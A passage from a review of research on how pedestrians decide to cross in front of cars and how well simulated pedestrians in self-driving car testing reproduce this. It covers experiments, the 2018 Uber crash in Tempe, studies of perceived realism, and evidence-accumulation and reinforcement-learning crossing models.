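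Experiments avoid some of this by controlling which gaps people see. In one interactive simulator, both young and old participants accepted a smaller gap when they crossed at the second gap in a stream of traffic than when they crossed at the first, but their crossings were no riskier. Impatience ought to have made the crossings riskier, so participants may instead have timed their start better after watching a car go by. In *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Interactions With Continuous Traffic*, Tian, Markkula and colleagues (2024) criticise crossing models for neglecting how people reach their decisions, and particularly for their use of waiting time in continuous traffic.

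The cleanest test would repeatedly offer the same person the same gap in traffic and record when she first takes it. Until more experiments do this, simulations in which pedestrians grow steadily bolder as they wait at the kerb rely on a plausible assumption and mixed data.

### Cars that slow down

A pedestrian has to guess whether an approaching car will give way. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions*, studied this with 30 people aged 20 to 67 and a virtual car with nobody at the wheel. The car approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h, starting 3 or 6 seconds away. In some trials it braked steadily from the start, in others it kept its speed for a while and then braked harder, and in the rest it drove past. Whenever it braked, it stopped 2.5 metres short of the pedestrian.

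For example, a car approaching at 40 km/h from 67 metres away either braked at about 1 m/s² throughout, or held its speed for 3.4 seconds and then braked at 2.3 m/s². Across 1,080 crossing trials, people started crossing earlier when the car began braking early.

The researchers also showed participants parts of the same approaches and asked whether the car was stopping or passing. People recognised early braking more accurately than late braking. They also tended to take low speed as a sign of yielding, whether or not the car was slowing down. People may therefore step out in front of a car that is approaching a crossing slowly but isn't going to stop.

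People also start crossing sooner when a car stops farther away. In an earlier experiment, whose data Wang, Ebel and colleagues compare with their simulated pedestrian, people set off sooner when the car stopped 8 metres short of the crossing than when it stopped 4 metres short. For *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), Lee, Rhee and colleagues had 37 people in Seoul cross virtual roads in front of small, medium and large driverless vehicles. With a large vehicle, crossings took 10.6 seconds on average if it did not yield and 8.5 if it yielded promptly, compared with 9.6 and 9.0 for a medium vehicle. Times within each condition varied by several seconds, so the experiment is better evidence that yielding speeds people up than that vehicle size matters. Lee (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're stopping for*, likewise found that 30 people in headsets crossed more often when the car was braking for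 them.

A driver, or driving software, can therefore change what a real pedestrian does by braking a second earlier. A scripted pedestrian that starts walking on a trigger does not respond to such signals.

### After stepping out

People often set off before the road in front of them is clear. In Cavallo and colleagues' experiment, participants started walking about a second before the rear of the first car passed them, aiming for the space behind it. Wang, Ebel and colleagues describe others who slow down, pause or stop at the kerb while they assess the traffic.

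People cross faster when the gap in traffic is shorter. Tian, Markkula and colleagues found that people took about 3.5 seconds to cross their 3.5-metre road in 5-second gaps, and 3.2 seconds in 3-second gaps. Lobjois and Cavallo (2009), in *The effects of aging on street-crossing behavior*, also found that both young and old people adjusted their crossing time to the time available. The walking speeds in the Tian study, 1.0 to 1.1 metres per second, are well below the 1.47 that CARLA gives its AI walker by default. Walking in a laboratory may explain part of the difference.

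Hurrying does not make up for a short gap. Of the people who accepted a 3-second gap, between 80 and 91%, depending on the car's speed, had not reached the far pavement when the second car, which did not brake, reached their line. On average they were about a third of a second short. The cars were 1.95 metres wide and drove in the middle of the lane, which left 0.78 metres between the car and the far kerb, or about 0.7 seconds of walking. The average person in this group had therefore cleared the car's path by roughly 0.35 seconds. Most testers would call a post-encroachment time (PET) that short a near miss.

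Some people give up halfway, but laboratory experiments seldom capture this, partly because of the instructions participants receive. Cavallo and colleagues, for instance, forbade running. Observations of real streets provide some of the missing evidence. According to Wang, Ebel and colleagues, Balwan and colleagues (2017) found that some people in the United Arab Emirates start to cross, judge the gap too small and retreat to the kerb, and Zhuang and Wu (2011) found that some people crossing unmarked roads in China run forward or step back when a car threatens them. Retreats seem to become more common as traffic gets denser.

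Muktadir (2024), in *Generative Pedestrian Behavior Modeling for Autonomous Vehicle Testing in Urban Roads*, catalogued pedestrians' movements from videos of real encounters with cars and distinguishes a flinch from a retreat. A flinch is a brief recoil that may leave the person either clear of the car or directly in front of it. A retreat is a longer, deliberate walk back. Driving software has less time to respond to a flinch, and the direction of a flinch is hard to predict. Videos like these show that people move in these ways but give little idea how often, since dramatic encounters attract more attention.

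### Wide roads

On a road with several lanes, a person can wait until every lane is clear or cross one lane at a time. Traffic engineers call these one-stage and rolling crossing. People tend to cross in one go when traffic is light and lane by lane when it is heavy, according to Wang, Ebel and colleagues, who draw on Zhang and colleagues' 2019 study of crossings without signals in China.

A pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second takes nearly 12 seconds to cross four lanes of 3.5 metres each. In busy traffic, a gap that long across all four lanes may never come. Each lane takes only about 3 seconds to cross, so someone willing to stand on the lines between lanes can use a series of short gaps.

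Such a person is difficult for driving software to handle because she stands still a metre or so from passing cars, and the software has to judge whether she is waiting for the car to pass or about to walk. A vehicle in one lane may also hide her from a car in the next. A scripted pedestrian who walks from kerb to kerb at constant speed doesn't test the software on this case.

### Who is crossing, and with whom

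Older people walk more slowly. In the experiment by Cavallo and colleagues, crossing took an average of 4.06 seconds for people in their twenties, 4.31 for those in their sixties and 4.56 for those in their seventies. Older people partly make up for this by waiting for longer gaps in traffic.

Older pedestrians compensate less well for their slower walking when cars are moving fast. Petzoldt's second experiment compared people aged 20 to 45 with people aged 65 to 80. At 30 km/h, the older group wanted gaps about 1.6 seconds longer. At 50 km/h, the two groups accepted almost the same gap, although the older people would have needed more time to cross. Oxley and colleagues found that many people over 75 chose gaps that were too short for them. A tester therefore cannot simulate an older pedestrian just by making a standard one walk more slowly, because older people's decisions change with the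 car's speed in a different way.

Other pedestrians also affect how people cross. Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, put 15 people in Spain and 15 in Australia at the same virtual crossing, built in CARLA, with simulated pedestrians waiting beside and opposite them. In some trials the simulated pedestrians waited until the car had stopped, and in others they walked out when it was still 25 metres away, or 3 seconds at 30 km/h.

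Participants tended to cross in the same gap as the group. The Spanish participants entered the road earlier when their companions were daring, even if the car did not yield, whereas the Australians did so only when the car was braking gently. Participants reported feeling less safe when the group was reckless, so they were not simply trusting the others' judgement.

Overall, the Spanish participants stepped out earlier than the Australians, but with only 15 people in each group, this is weak evidence of a difference between the countries. The groups also used different headsets, and 60% of the participants in Sydney were of Asian origin. Pelé and colleagues (2017) observed real crossings in France and Japan, which provide better evidence that culture matters. According to Martín Serrano and colleagues, the Japanese pedestrians in that study were half as likely as the French to be influenced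 by other people's behaviour at a red light. Software trained on pedestrians in one city may misjudge people in another.

Distracted people do not all behave alike either. In one of Muktadir's videos, a man stands in the road talking to a taxi driver until an approaching vehicle has almost reached him, then jumps aside. Tian suggests in a doctoral thesis that other distracted pedestrians may shift their attention between the road and the distraction depending on the traffic, for instance the size of the gaps. A simulated pedestrian who ignores all cars therefore represents the man by the taxi reasonably well, but poorly represents someone who glances up before stepping out.

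### Crossing where there is no crossing

People also cross where there is no marked crossing, and they often break the rules. Petzoldt cites a review of 6,434 pedestrian crashes in Florida that found the pedestrian at fault in 53%. A self-driving car has to cope with these pedestrians regardless of who is at fault.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk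 into the car's path.

The NTSB also found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber's engineers had designed it to avoid needless emergency stops. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, as the driver was looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management.

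The engineers had built the car on a false assumption about where people walk. That assumption was in the driving software, so it does not by itself prove that simulation failed. A company can run good tests and ignore the results, or never run the relevant test. But a tester who makes the same assumption cannot discover the mistake. With CARLA's default settings, for example, the AI walker would never cross the road where Herzberg did.

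### Real crossings and scripted ones

Wang, Ebel and colleagues say the AI walker hesitates and aborts crossings. This fits how it stops at the kerb and sometimes changes destination on the road, although neither behaviour depends on how fast a car is coming. The table uses a stricter standard, based on whether each design responds to the car roughly as people do.

| What people do | Walk on a trigger | CARLA's AI walker | Social force model | Fixed TTA threshold | Replayed recording |
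|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross more often as TTA rises | No | All or nothing, at 6 metres | No decision to wait or go | All or nothing | No |
| Accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars | Only as a side effect of a distance trigger | Yes, but far too strongly | Only as a side effect of pushes that depend on distance | No | No |
| Perhaps accept shorter gaps after waiting | No | No; gives up after 60 seconds | No | No | Only as recorded |
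| Start sooner when a car brakes early | No | No; a stopped car nearby can hold her back | Only if the push depends on the car's speed | Yes, if the simulator keeps checking TTA | No |
| Run, stop or step back on the road | No | Steers around cars, but does not judge the danger | Slows or drifts away from cars | No | Only as recorded |
| Cross wide roads lane by lane | No | No | May hover between lanes | Only if the tester adds a check at each lane | Only as recorded |
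| Differ from one another in caution | Only in settings the tester varies | In speed and permitted routes, not in judging gaps | Only in settings the tester varies | Only if the tester varies the threshold | Yes, but without regard to the tested car |
| Cross away from marked crossings | Yes, if the tester places her there | Not by default | Yes, if the tester allows it | Yes, if the tester places her there | Only as recorded |

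## Do people judge simulated driving tests to be safe and realistic?

Another way to check a simulation is to show it to people and ask whether the driving seems safe and the scene realistic. In *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) did this with 50 people, using a set-up they called SDC-Alabaster, to find out whether a common oracle matches human judgement.

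That oracle is the out-of-bounds metric, which fails a car only for leaving its lane. Researchers often use it to judge automatically generated tests because a computer can easily check for this. But a car can drive dangerously without leaving its lane. Birchler and colleagues describe one test that the car passed despite running a red light, and another that it passed despite ignoring a speed bump and heading for solid posts at 50 km/h.

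### How safe the tests seemed

Participants used BeamNG.tech, a simulator in which car bodies bend and break in a crash, and then CARLA, in which car bodies stay rigid. With each simulator they watched first on a screen, then through a headset from outside the car, and then through the headset from the driver's seat. In each view they had a warm-up, a drive without obstacles and a drive with them. The obstacles included speed bumps and posts in BeamNG.tech, and other vehicles and a cyclist in CARLA. Participants rated the safety of the drives with and without obstacles from 1 (very unsafe) to 5 (very safe). Finally, they repeated the driver's view in CARLA with a keyboard that let them change the car's speed but not steer it.

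The table compares the ratings. The percentage is the chance that a randomly chosen rating from the first group is higher than a randomly chosen one from the second, counting ties as half. A value of 50% would mean no difference.

| Comparison | Chance that the first rating is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests against failing tests | 66% | < 0.001 |
| No obstacles against obstacles, when the car left its lane | 71% | < 0.001 |
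| No obstacles against obstacles, when the car stayed in its lane | 56% | 0.06 |
| Speed control against no speed control | 60% | 0.013 |
| No obstacles against obstacles, with speed control | 63% | 0.026 |
| No obstacles against obstacles, without speed control | 64% | 0.013 |

Participants broadly agreed with the oracle, rating passing tests safer than failing ones. But when the car left its lane, they gave much lower ratings if there were obstacles, and many comments mention the car hitting one. The oracle's result is the same whether a car drifts onto empty grass or into a post. One participant rated a drive as safe although the car's wheels had gone onto the grass.

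When the car stayed in its lane, obstacles made no significant difference to the ratings. But the p-value of 0.06 is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so obstacles may have lowered these ratings slightly too.

The headset made no significant difference either (p = 0.16), and the paper contradicts itself about whether the drives seemed slightly safer with or without it. All these p-values are only a rough guide, because the statistical test treats every rating as independent, even though each participant gave more than a dozen.

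People felt safer when they could control the car's speed, but they had always watched it drive without that control first. One participant wrote that they knew by then where the car would go wrong, and another that they had already come to trust it. Practice may explain part of the difference. Birchler and colleagues also conclude that obstacles caused more discomfort when people could control the speed, but the ratings don't support this, because obstacles lowered them by about the same amount with or without control.

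People can feel safer without being safer. One participant used the keyboard to stop at a stop sign, still crashed at the roundabout, and gave a neutral rating. So when an oracle's verdict differs from a person's, the oracle is sometimes right.

### What made the simulators seem realistic

Participants also rated how realistic each simulator was and explained their rating. The researchers sorted 100 of these explanations into seven categories, and some fitted more than one.

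| Category | What the comments were about | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| World objects | Looks and design of cars, landscape and weather | 32 | 14 |
| Dynamics | Whether cars move and crash as physics requires | 16 | 11 |
| Traffic elements | Placement, size and number of things on the road | 11 | 14 |
| Immersion | The feeling of being there | 16 | 2 |
| Road | Shape and surface of the road | 9 | 5 |
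| Traffic rules | Obeying the law and common sense | 4 | 6 |
| Others | Anything else | 0 | 1 |

People commented most on appearance, and mostly favourably. Apart from the single comment under "others", criticism outnumbered praise only for traffic elements (14 to 11) and traffic rules (6 to 4). These two categories are the closest to how other road users behave, where one would expect scripted traffic to do badly. But the differences could easily be due to chance, and many of the comments about rules concern the tested car itself. The counts also cover only what people happened to mention, and those who wrote about the grass and the dashboard may have had no opinion about the traffic.

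Participants aged 18 to 30 rated the tests 17% more realistic than older participants did. But 34 of the 50 participants were in the younger group and most of the others were between 31 and 35, so this barely compares young people with old people.

The study's tests covered lane keeping and obstacles, and none was about a pedestrian crossing the road. Of the 50 participants, 37 came from academic computer science. The study is good evidence that an oracle's result can differ from a person's judgement, but it does not measure how realistic scripted pedestrians seem.

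### Ratings of simulated pedestrians

Few studies ask people to rate simulated pedestrians directly. The clearest numbers come from *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 51 people with a background in transport engineering watched 12 short videos of a car and a pedestrian on a collision course, seen from above, and rated how realistic the interaction was from 1 to 5. The videos covered four encounters, each in three versions: one produced by CARLA's default controllers, one produced by a model trained on recorded near misses and then in simulation, and one that replayed the paths of real people and vehicles.

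The default CARLA videos scored between 2.29 and 2.57, and the learned ones between 3.96 and 4.08. The best real encounter scored 4.37, but the real encounters averaged only 0.01 points higher than the learned ones, so the other three must have averaged about 3.9. Viewers don't give even real behaviour the top score, so a model that scores 4 may have little room to improve.

Before comparing the scores, Pu and colleagues excluded seven participants, six of whom had given nearly every video the same high score. This is debatable, since those participants may honestly have seen no difference between CARLA and reality, but it doesn't change the main result. Even if all seven had been included and had seen no difference, the average gap between CARLA and the real encounters would have shrunk only from 1.6 points to 1.4.

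It is less clear what viewers disliked about the CARLA videos, because they rated the whole encounter. The researchers attribute the low scores to CARLA's cars, which brake too late or too abruptly. A better test of the pedestrian would keep the car's driving the same and change only the person crossing. There were only four encounters, so the scores may also depend on which ones the researchers picked.

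Other studies come closer to rating the pedestrian alone but publish less detail. In *Crowdsourced Qualitative Evaluation of Pedestrian Movement Models*, Malcolm, Grigoropoulos and colleagues (2021) say that evaluations of pedestrian models often ignore how realistic an individual pedestrian seems. They propose showing online participants short clips of pedestrians whose movement comes from either a model or a recording, and comparing the ratings. They tried this method in a small proof of concept.

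*In Search of Social Presence* (Himmels, Peintner and colleagues, 2024) tested drivers' reactions to pedestrians in a virtual-reality simulator. The pedestrians' movements came either from motion capture, which records a real person's body movements, or from a current pedestrian model. The recorded movements gave drivers a stronger impression that a real person was there. When asked what set the realistic pedestrians apart, drivers mentioned head movements, explicit gestures and hesitation before stepping into the road. The 20 participants in *PedVR*, who walked among virtual pedestrians and did no driving, also preferred figures that used their gaze.

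Some ratings of "pedestrian realism" measure appearance and movement rather than crossing behaviour. For *WorldLens* (2025), annotators score pedestrians in computer-generated driving videos from 1 to 10, based on body proportions, clothing and smooth movement. A pedestrian who walks out in front of a lorry could therefore still get a high score.

### Why perceived and behavioural realism come apart

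Perceived realism is how realistic a simulation seems to the people who watch or experience it, and it needs a different test from behavioural realism. Wang, Ebel and colleagues compare their simulated pedestrian with published data on how people cross, while Pu and colleagues asked viewers for their opinion. *WorldLens* shows one way the two kinds of realism can differ, because viewers may be judging the pedestrian's body and ignoring its crossing decision. Viewers can also be wrong about how people behave.

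In *A Turing test for crowds*, Webster and Amos (2020) used recordings of people walking through the hall of a university building in Edinburgh. They simulated the same hall with a social force model, using the same number of people and the same pattern of arrivals and exits. They drew both crowds from above as dots with arrows, so that the people's appearance could not reveal which crowd was real. In the first trial, 384 students watched six pairs of 30-second clips and chose which crowd in each pair they thought was real.

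The students averaged 1.6 correct answers out of six, where guessing would have averaged 3. By chance, about 12 students would have got all six right or all six wrong, but 154 did, and 140 of those got all six wrong. Those 140 could tell the two kinds of crowd apart, but they thought the simulation was real. In a second trial, another 156 students saw the clips one at a time and labelled an average of 4.47 out of 12 correctly, compared with 6 expected from guessing.

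The students' comments help explain the mistake. Seventy-two students took sudden changes of movement as a sign of simulation, and 22 expected real people to avoid one another and simulated ones to collide. In fact, the real people turned abruptly, passed close together and stood around in groups, while the simulated people walked smoothly and purposefully.

Part of the effect may be an artefact. The camera that recorded the real crowd sometimes recorded the wrong direction for a person, which made the arrow flick. Webster and Amos added similar flicks to the simulated crowd, but they matched the amount by eye, so the real crowd may still have looked more glitchy. The simulation matched the real crowd's spacing and alignment, but its people walked faster, at an average of 1.63 metres per second compared with 1.17. Still, a camera fault cannot explain why people stood in groups, which some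 students also took as a sign of simulation.

A crowd in a hall has no cars to avoid, so the result may not carry over to a street. Drivers in Himmels and colleagues' study took hesitation as a sign of a realistic pedestrian. Perhaps viewers take a pause for caution when they can see a head turning towards the traffic, but for a fault when they see only a dot. If so, people rating a model from above, as in Pu and colleagues' study, could mark it down for the hesitation that real pedestrians show at the kerb.

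Viewers' judgements and measurements can also agree. *A Perceptually-Validated Metric for Crowd Trajectory Quality Evaluation* (2021) scores simulated walkers automatically, using ranges of values from real data, and its scores are in line with how people perceive the same movements. It covers people walking to a destination, which most viewers have seen far more often than near misses.

Even people who take part in a simulation and find it realistic may not behave as they would in real life. In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024), people acting as pedestrians were more cautious in virtual reality than at the real crossing.

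Perceived realism matters a great deal in a driving simulator with a human at the wheel, because a driver who finds the pedestrian artificial may not brake as they would on a real street. Driving software has no such impressions, but it may use some of the same cues. In *Capturing and Simulating Realistic Pedestrian Movements*, Sprenger (2025) criticises simulations for relying on game animations that lack the cues needed to recognise a decision to cross. If the software under test predicts crossings from head turns, for instance, simulating a pedestrian who never turns her head affects the result. In an earlier version of *A Turing Test for Crowds*, Webster and Amos (2019) similarly warned against relying on entertainment software in safety-critical studies without careful modification.

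Viewers also judge one crossing at a time, while much of behavioural realism depends on how often people do each thing. Better animation would not solve this problem. In an experiment by Tian, Markkula and colleagues, people crossed in 3-second gaps in about a quarter of trials. A simulated pedestrian with a fixed 4-second threshold never would, but every clip of her looks plausible because people also declined those gaps in the other three quarters of trials. The difference would show only in a count over many runs.

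The reverse error, rejecting a crossing that real people make, is more dangerous for testing. People in the same experiment still crossed in 6% of trials when the gap was 2 seconds. Viewers might well call such a crossing unrealistic, because hardly anyone they know would do it. A tester who used their ratings to filter simulated crossings would then remove the ones most likely to expose a fault in the car.

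## Can a model of perception and decision reproduce human crossing?

Researchers call a pedestrian model human-like if they have built or fitted it to reproduce measured crossings, rather than to look right to viewers. Some of these models start from psychological theories of how people see an approaching car, decide whether to cross and then move.

### Evidence that builds up to a decision

Real people look for a while before they decide to cross, unlike a scripted pedestrian with a fixed gap threshold. In evidence accumulation models, a person adds up evidence for crossing from moment to moment, mixed with random noise, and sets off when the total reaches a threshold. Psychologists have mostly used these models for laboratory tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting.

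Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, applied the idea to a pedestrian at the kerb. In their model, the total $A$ changes as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = -\alpha A(t) + s(t) + \varepsilon(t)$$

Here $s(t)$ is what the pedestrian sees at that moment, $\varepsilon(t)$ is the noise, and $\alpha$ makes old evidence fade. The input $s$ is positive if the car seems far enough away and negative if it doesn't. It depends on an adjusted time to arrival (TTA):

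$$\bar{\tau} = \tau + \beta_D\left(\frac{D}{v'} - \tau\right) + \beta_{\dot\tau}(\dot\tau + 1), \qquad s = \arctan\big(m(\bar{\tau} - \bar{\tau}')\big)$$

The car's actual TTA is $\tau$, its distance is $D$, and $v'$ is the speed the pedestrian expects of a car, which the researchers set at 50 km/h. The first adjustment therefore subtracts time from the TTA of cars slower than 50 km/h and adds time for faster ones. The second depends on $\dot\tau$, the rate at which the TTA is changing. For a car at constant speed, $\dot\tau$ is −1 and the adjustment is zero. For a braking car, the adjustment adds time.

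Pekkanen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 20 people who wore virtual-reality headsets, watched a single car approach a zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. In the best fit, $\alpha$ was 1.84, $\beta_D$ 0.75, $\beta_{\dot\tau}$ 0.59, $m$ 0.59 and $\bar{\tau}'$ 1.64 seconds, and the pedestrian set off when $A$ passed 0.84. The table applies these values to three cars, each 4.58 seconds away. The last column gives the level at which the evidence would settle with constant input and no noise.

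| Car | Distance | Adjusted TTA | Input $s$ | Evidence settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h, constant speed | 32 m | 2.9 s | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 50 km/h, constant speed | 64 m | 4.6 s | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| 50 km/h, braking to stop 4 m short | 64 m | 4.9 s | 1.09 | 0.59 |

None of these levels reaches the threshold of 0.84, so the pedestrian crosses in front of these cars only if noise pushes the evidence above it. That happens more often when the evidence is close to the threshold. The model therefore produces a gradual acceptance curve and predicts more crossings in front of a faster car with the same TTA, as in experiments with people. But several of the fitted values can change together without much effect on the fit, so they aren't reliable measurements of anything in people's heads.

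The model also explains a pattern that a gap threshold does not. When a car brakes for them, people tend to cross either early or just before it stops, and seldom in between. The TTA of the braking car in the table falls from 4.6 seconds to 2.2 as it comes closer, even though the car is slowing down throughout. The TTA reaches its minimum after 6.4 seconds, when the car is 8 metres away, and then rises, climbing steeply in the last two seconds before the car stops. Anyone who did not take the gap at the start therefore sees it get worse for several seconds.

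Across the different approaches, the model's average crossing time was off by 0.22 seconds for cars at constant speed and 0.47 seconds for yielding cars. Pekkanen and colleagues then tested the model on 40 other people, who walked across a projected road between two cars. They kept most of the fitted values and re-estimated one, which sets when the pedestrian treats a car as having passed. They also added a term for flashing headlights, which had about the same effect as an extra 0.94 seconds of TTA. The errors for yielding cars were similar to the earlier one, at 0.44 seconds without flashing headlights and 0.52 seconds with them.

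In both experiments, the simulated pedestrian sometimes set off at short TTAs when almost none of the participants did. In a test of driving software, such crossings would cause false alarms. The researchers also fitted one set of values to all participants, so their simulated pedestrian is too inconsistent from one gap to the next, as is one that follows the pooled acceptance curve. The model covers only someone standing at the kerb, so a tester has to add the walking.

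Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, reviewed 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation to traffic. They report mixed results for pedestrians. When Tian and colleagues reused the accumulation model in 2025 without refitting it, it matched the data in fewer conditions than a model with a perceptual threshold. Most of the publications tested their models only on the data used to fit them, and 23 of the 28 share an author with the review. Brain recordings provide some support for accumulation. Ma, Yan and Ma (2026), in *Modelling cognitive load using drift-diffusion models in pedestrian street-crossing*, gave people a mental task while they decided whether to cross. According to Bontje and colleagues, in the best-fitting model the task made people respond more weakly to the evidence, and their brain activity was consistent with this.

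### COMMOTIONS

At a real crossing, the pedestrian and the driver also try to predict what the other will do. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, built a model in which both reason this way, which later work calls COMMOTIONS. The model has the same structure for the pedestrian and the driver, but only the pedestrian part is needed when a driving program replaces the driver.

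Her eyes give her a noisy reading of the car's position. She combines successive readings with a Kalman filter, a standard method for turning uncertain measurements into a running estimate of position and speed. At each moment she then considers a few changes to her walking speed and estimates what each would be worth:

$$V_a = \sum_b P(b \mid a)\, V(a \mid b)$$

Here $a$ is her own action and $b$ is the driver's possible action, either going first or giving way. Suppose that starting to walk is worth 0.6 to her if the driver gives way and −0.9 if not. Walking is then worth 0.15 if she thinks the driver is 70% likely to give way, and −0.15 if she thinks it is 50%. Her estimate of that probability depends on how the car has been moving and on what would suit the driver, given her own action.

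She doesn't act on a single estimate. The value of each action accumulates over time,

$$\hat{V}_a(k) = \left(1 - \frac{\Delta t}{T}\right)\hat{V}_a(k-1) + \frac{\Delta t}{T}\,V_a(k)$$

where $k$ counts time steps of length $\Delta t$ and $T$ sets how slowly she changes her mind. She adjusts her speed only when the accumulated value of doing so exceeds that of carrying on as before by a set margin. Pekkanen and colleagues' pedestrian accumulates evidence that the gap is long enough, whereas this one accumulates the worth of an action. Movement follows in distinct adjustments, each of which changes her speed in a fixed pattern.

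Markkula and colleagues arrived at this design by starting with something simpler and checking which of five known habits each version could show.

| Version | Habits it could show |
|---|---|
| Values only the next half second | Pedestrian slows before crossing in front of a yielding car; pedestrian starts before the car has stopped |
| The same, with reasoning about the other's intentions | In some variants, pedestrian also slows before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding |
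| Values the longer future, and considers how one's own actions affect the other | The first two habits; driver brakes harder than necessary to encourage the pedestrian; driver speeds up slightly to claim priority |
| The same, with noisy vision | All five |

Noise in the simulated pedestrian's vision makes her hesitate because overestimating the car's distance is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose she needs 3 seconds to cross and the car is 4 seconds away, but her estimates range from 2.5 to 5.5 seconds. She gains little if the car is further away than she thinks, but it may hit her if it is nearer, so she slows down to get a better look. When the researchers added the same kind of noise to the values she assigns to her options instead of to her vision, her speed wavered but she did not clearly hesitate.

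### Artificial individuals

The model has adjustable parameters, such as how noisy the pedestrian's vision is and how much she discounts the future. Markkula and colleagues tried ten values of each, up to 100,000 combinations for a single version of the model, and kept those that produced plausible behaviour. They did not measure the values in real people. To preserve variety, they accepted combinations that produced only three of the five habits in the first round of tests. Each combination they kept represents one person, whose behaviour varies between encounters because of noise.

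The researchers then compared 500 of these simulated people with participants crossing between two cars. The experiment had 7,200 trials, including those from Pekkanen and colleagues' second group. Only versions of the model with both the Kalman filter and accumulation reproduced the early and late peaks in crossing times. The researchers used this result to help choose the final version, so it was not an independent test of that version.

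The independent test used 32 pairs of people, with one person in a driving simulator and the other on foot in a linked laboratory. The pairs met 1,280 times in total on the same virtual road. The car started 3 to 7 seconds away, and some encounters had a zebra crossing. The model had not been fitted to these encounters, but it predicted well how often the pedestrian went first in each condition.

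Before both comparisons, Markkula and colleagues removed combinations that got stuck. In the first, these were pedestrians who still would not cross after the car had fully yielded, and in the second, cases where the driver or the pedestrian had not entered the crossing area within 20 seconds. The researchers blame these failures partly on how they wrote the accumulation step. Removing them is reasonable for a tester who wants usable pedestrians, but it makes the agreement look somewhat better than it would for the full model.

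Nobody has matched the mix of artificial people to a real population, which is a larger problem for testing. A reckless type of pedestrian may be common in the model but rare on the street. Testers can therefore use the model to look for kinds of people a car may handle badly, but not to estimate how often the car would meet them. Wang, Dogar and colleagues have since used the model to test a car and tune its braking.

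### The best behaviour within human limits

COMMOTIONS needs a separate rule for each part of the decision. Bounded optimality replaces most of these rules with one assumption, that people do the best they can within their limits. A pedestrian who sees distances poorly leaves a larger margin, and one who finds running tiring waits for a gap she can walk through. The modeller specifies the limits and goals, and a computer works out the behaviour.

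The computer usually does this by reinforcement learning, the same trial-and-error method with which Vasquez and Farooq trained a car to brake. It looks for the policy $\pi$, a rule that turns what the pedestrian perceives into an action, with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training does not require recordings of real people. The modeller uses them afterwards to adjust the limits or check the result.

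*Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (Wang, Dogar and Markkula, 2025) tested how much perceptual and motor limits contribute to realistic behaviour. A simulated pedestrian and a simulated driver were trained together, so that each learned to deal with the other. The pedestrian earned 40 points for getting across the road, and the driver earned 40 for getting past the crossing. Both lost half a point per second and 40 points in a collision. The driver also lost 30 points for failing to give way to a pedestrian close to the crossing.

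The researchers compared four versions of the model. The first had no human limits. The second limited vision, so errors in judging distance grew as the other party got further away. The pedestrian also chose where to look and saw less precisely to the side. At the smallest error setting the researchers allowed, the typical error was about 8 metres for a car 40 metres away and 0.6 metres for one 10 metres away. The third limited movement, so the pedestrian could change speed only from one step to the next, which took effort, and the driver's braking built up gradually. The fourth had both sets of limits.

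For comparison, they used recordings from a zebra crossing without signals in Leeds. From 311 pedestrians and 49,167 vehicles, they kept only the 34 encounters that involved one pedestrian and one vehicle, with both in view for at least six seconds. They also trained a behavioural cloning model, which learns to copy the recorded movements. In the table, the first column of numbers measures how much the simulated speeds, distances and other quantities differ from the real ones. Lower is better in every column.

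| Version | Mismatch score | Average position error | Final position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.92 | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |
| No limits | 3.57 | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
| Limited vision | 3.28 | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Limited movement | 3.19 | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Both | 2.42 | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |

Without limits on movement, simulated pedestrians dashed across so fast that they always went first and drivers hardly had to slow down. With limits on movement alone, simulated drivers braked earlier and harder than real ones, perhaps because they were too sure of what the pedestrian would do. With limits on both movement and perception, braking was closer to the real pattern, though still slightly early. The simulated pedestrian also learned to look towards the approaching car when it mattered, without being directly rewarded for it. This could help test driving software that predicts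 crossings from where people look.

The best version still ended up 5.4 metres from the recorded positions on average, more than a car's length. It also tended to get the order wrong, usually sending the pedestrian first in encounters where the real vehicle had gone first. This is a serious error in a test of driving software because it changes who has to give way.

Wang, Dogar and Markkula fitted the limits to the same 34 encounters they used to judge the result. When they repeated the comparison, holding back a third of the data each time, the five models ranked in the same order, so the advantage of having both limits is probably real. The model also beat behavioural cloning, but that is less meaningful because 34 encounters are very few for a method that learns only by copying.

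### A pedestrian who keeps deciding

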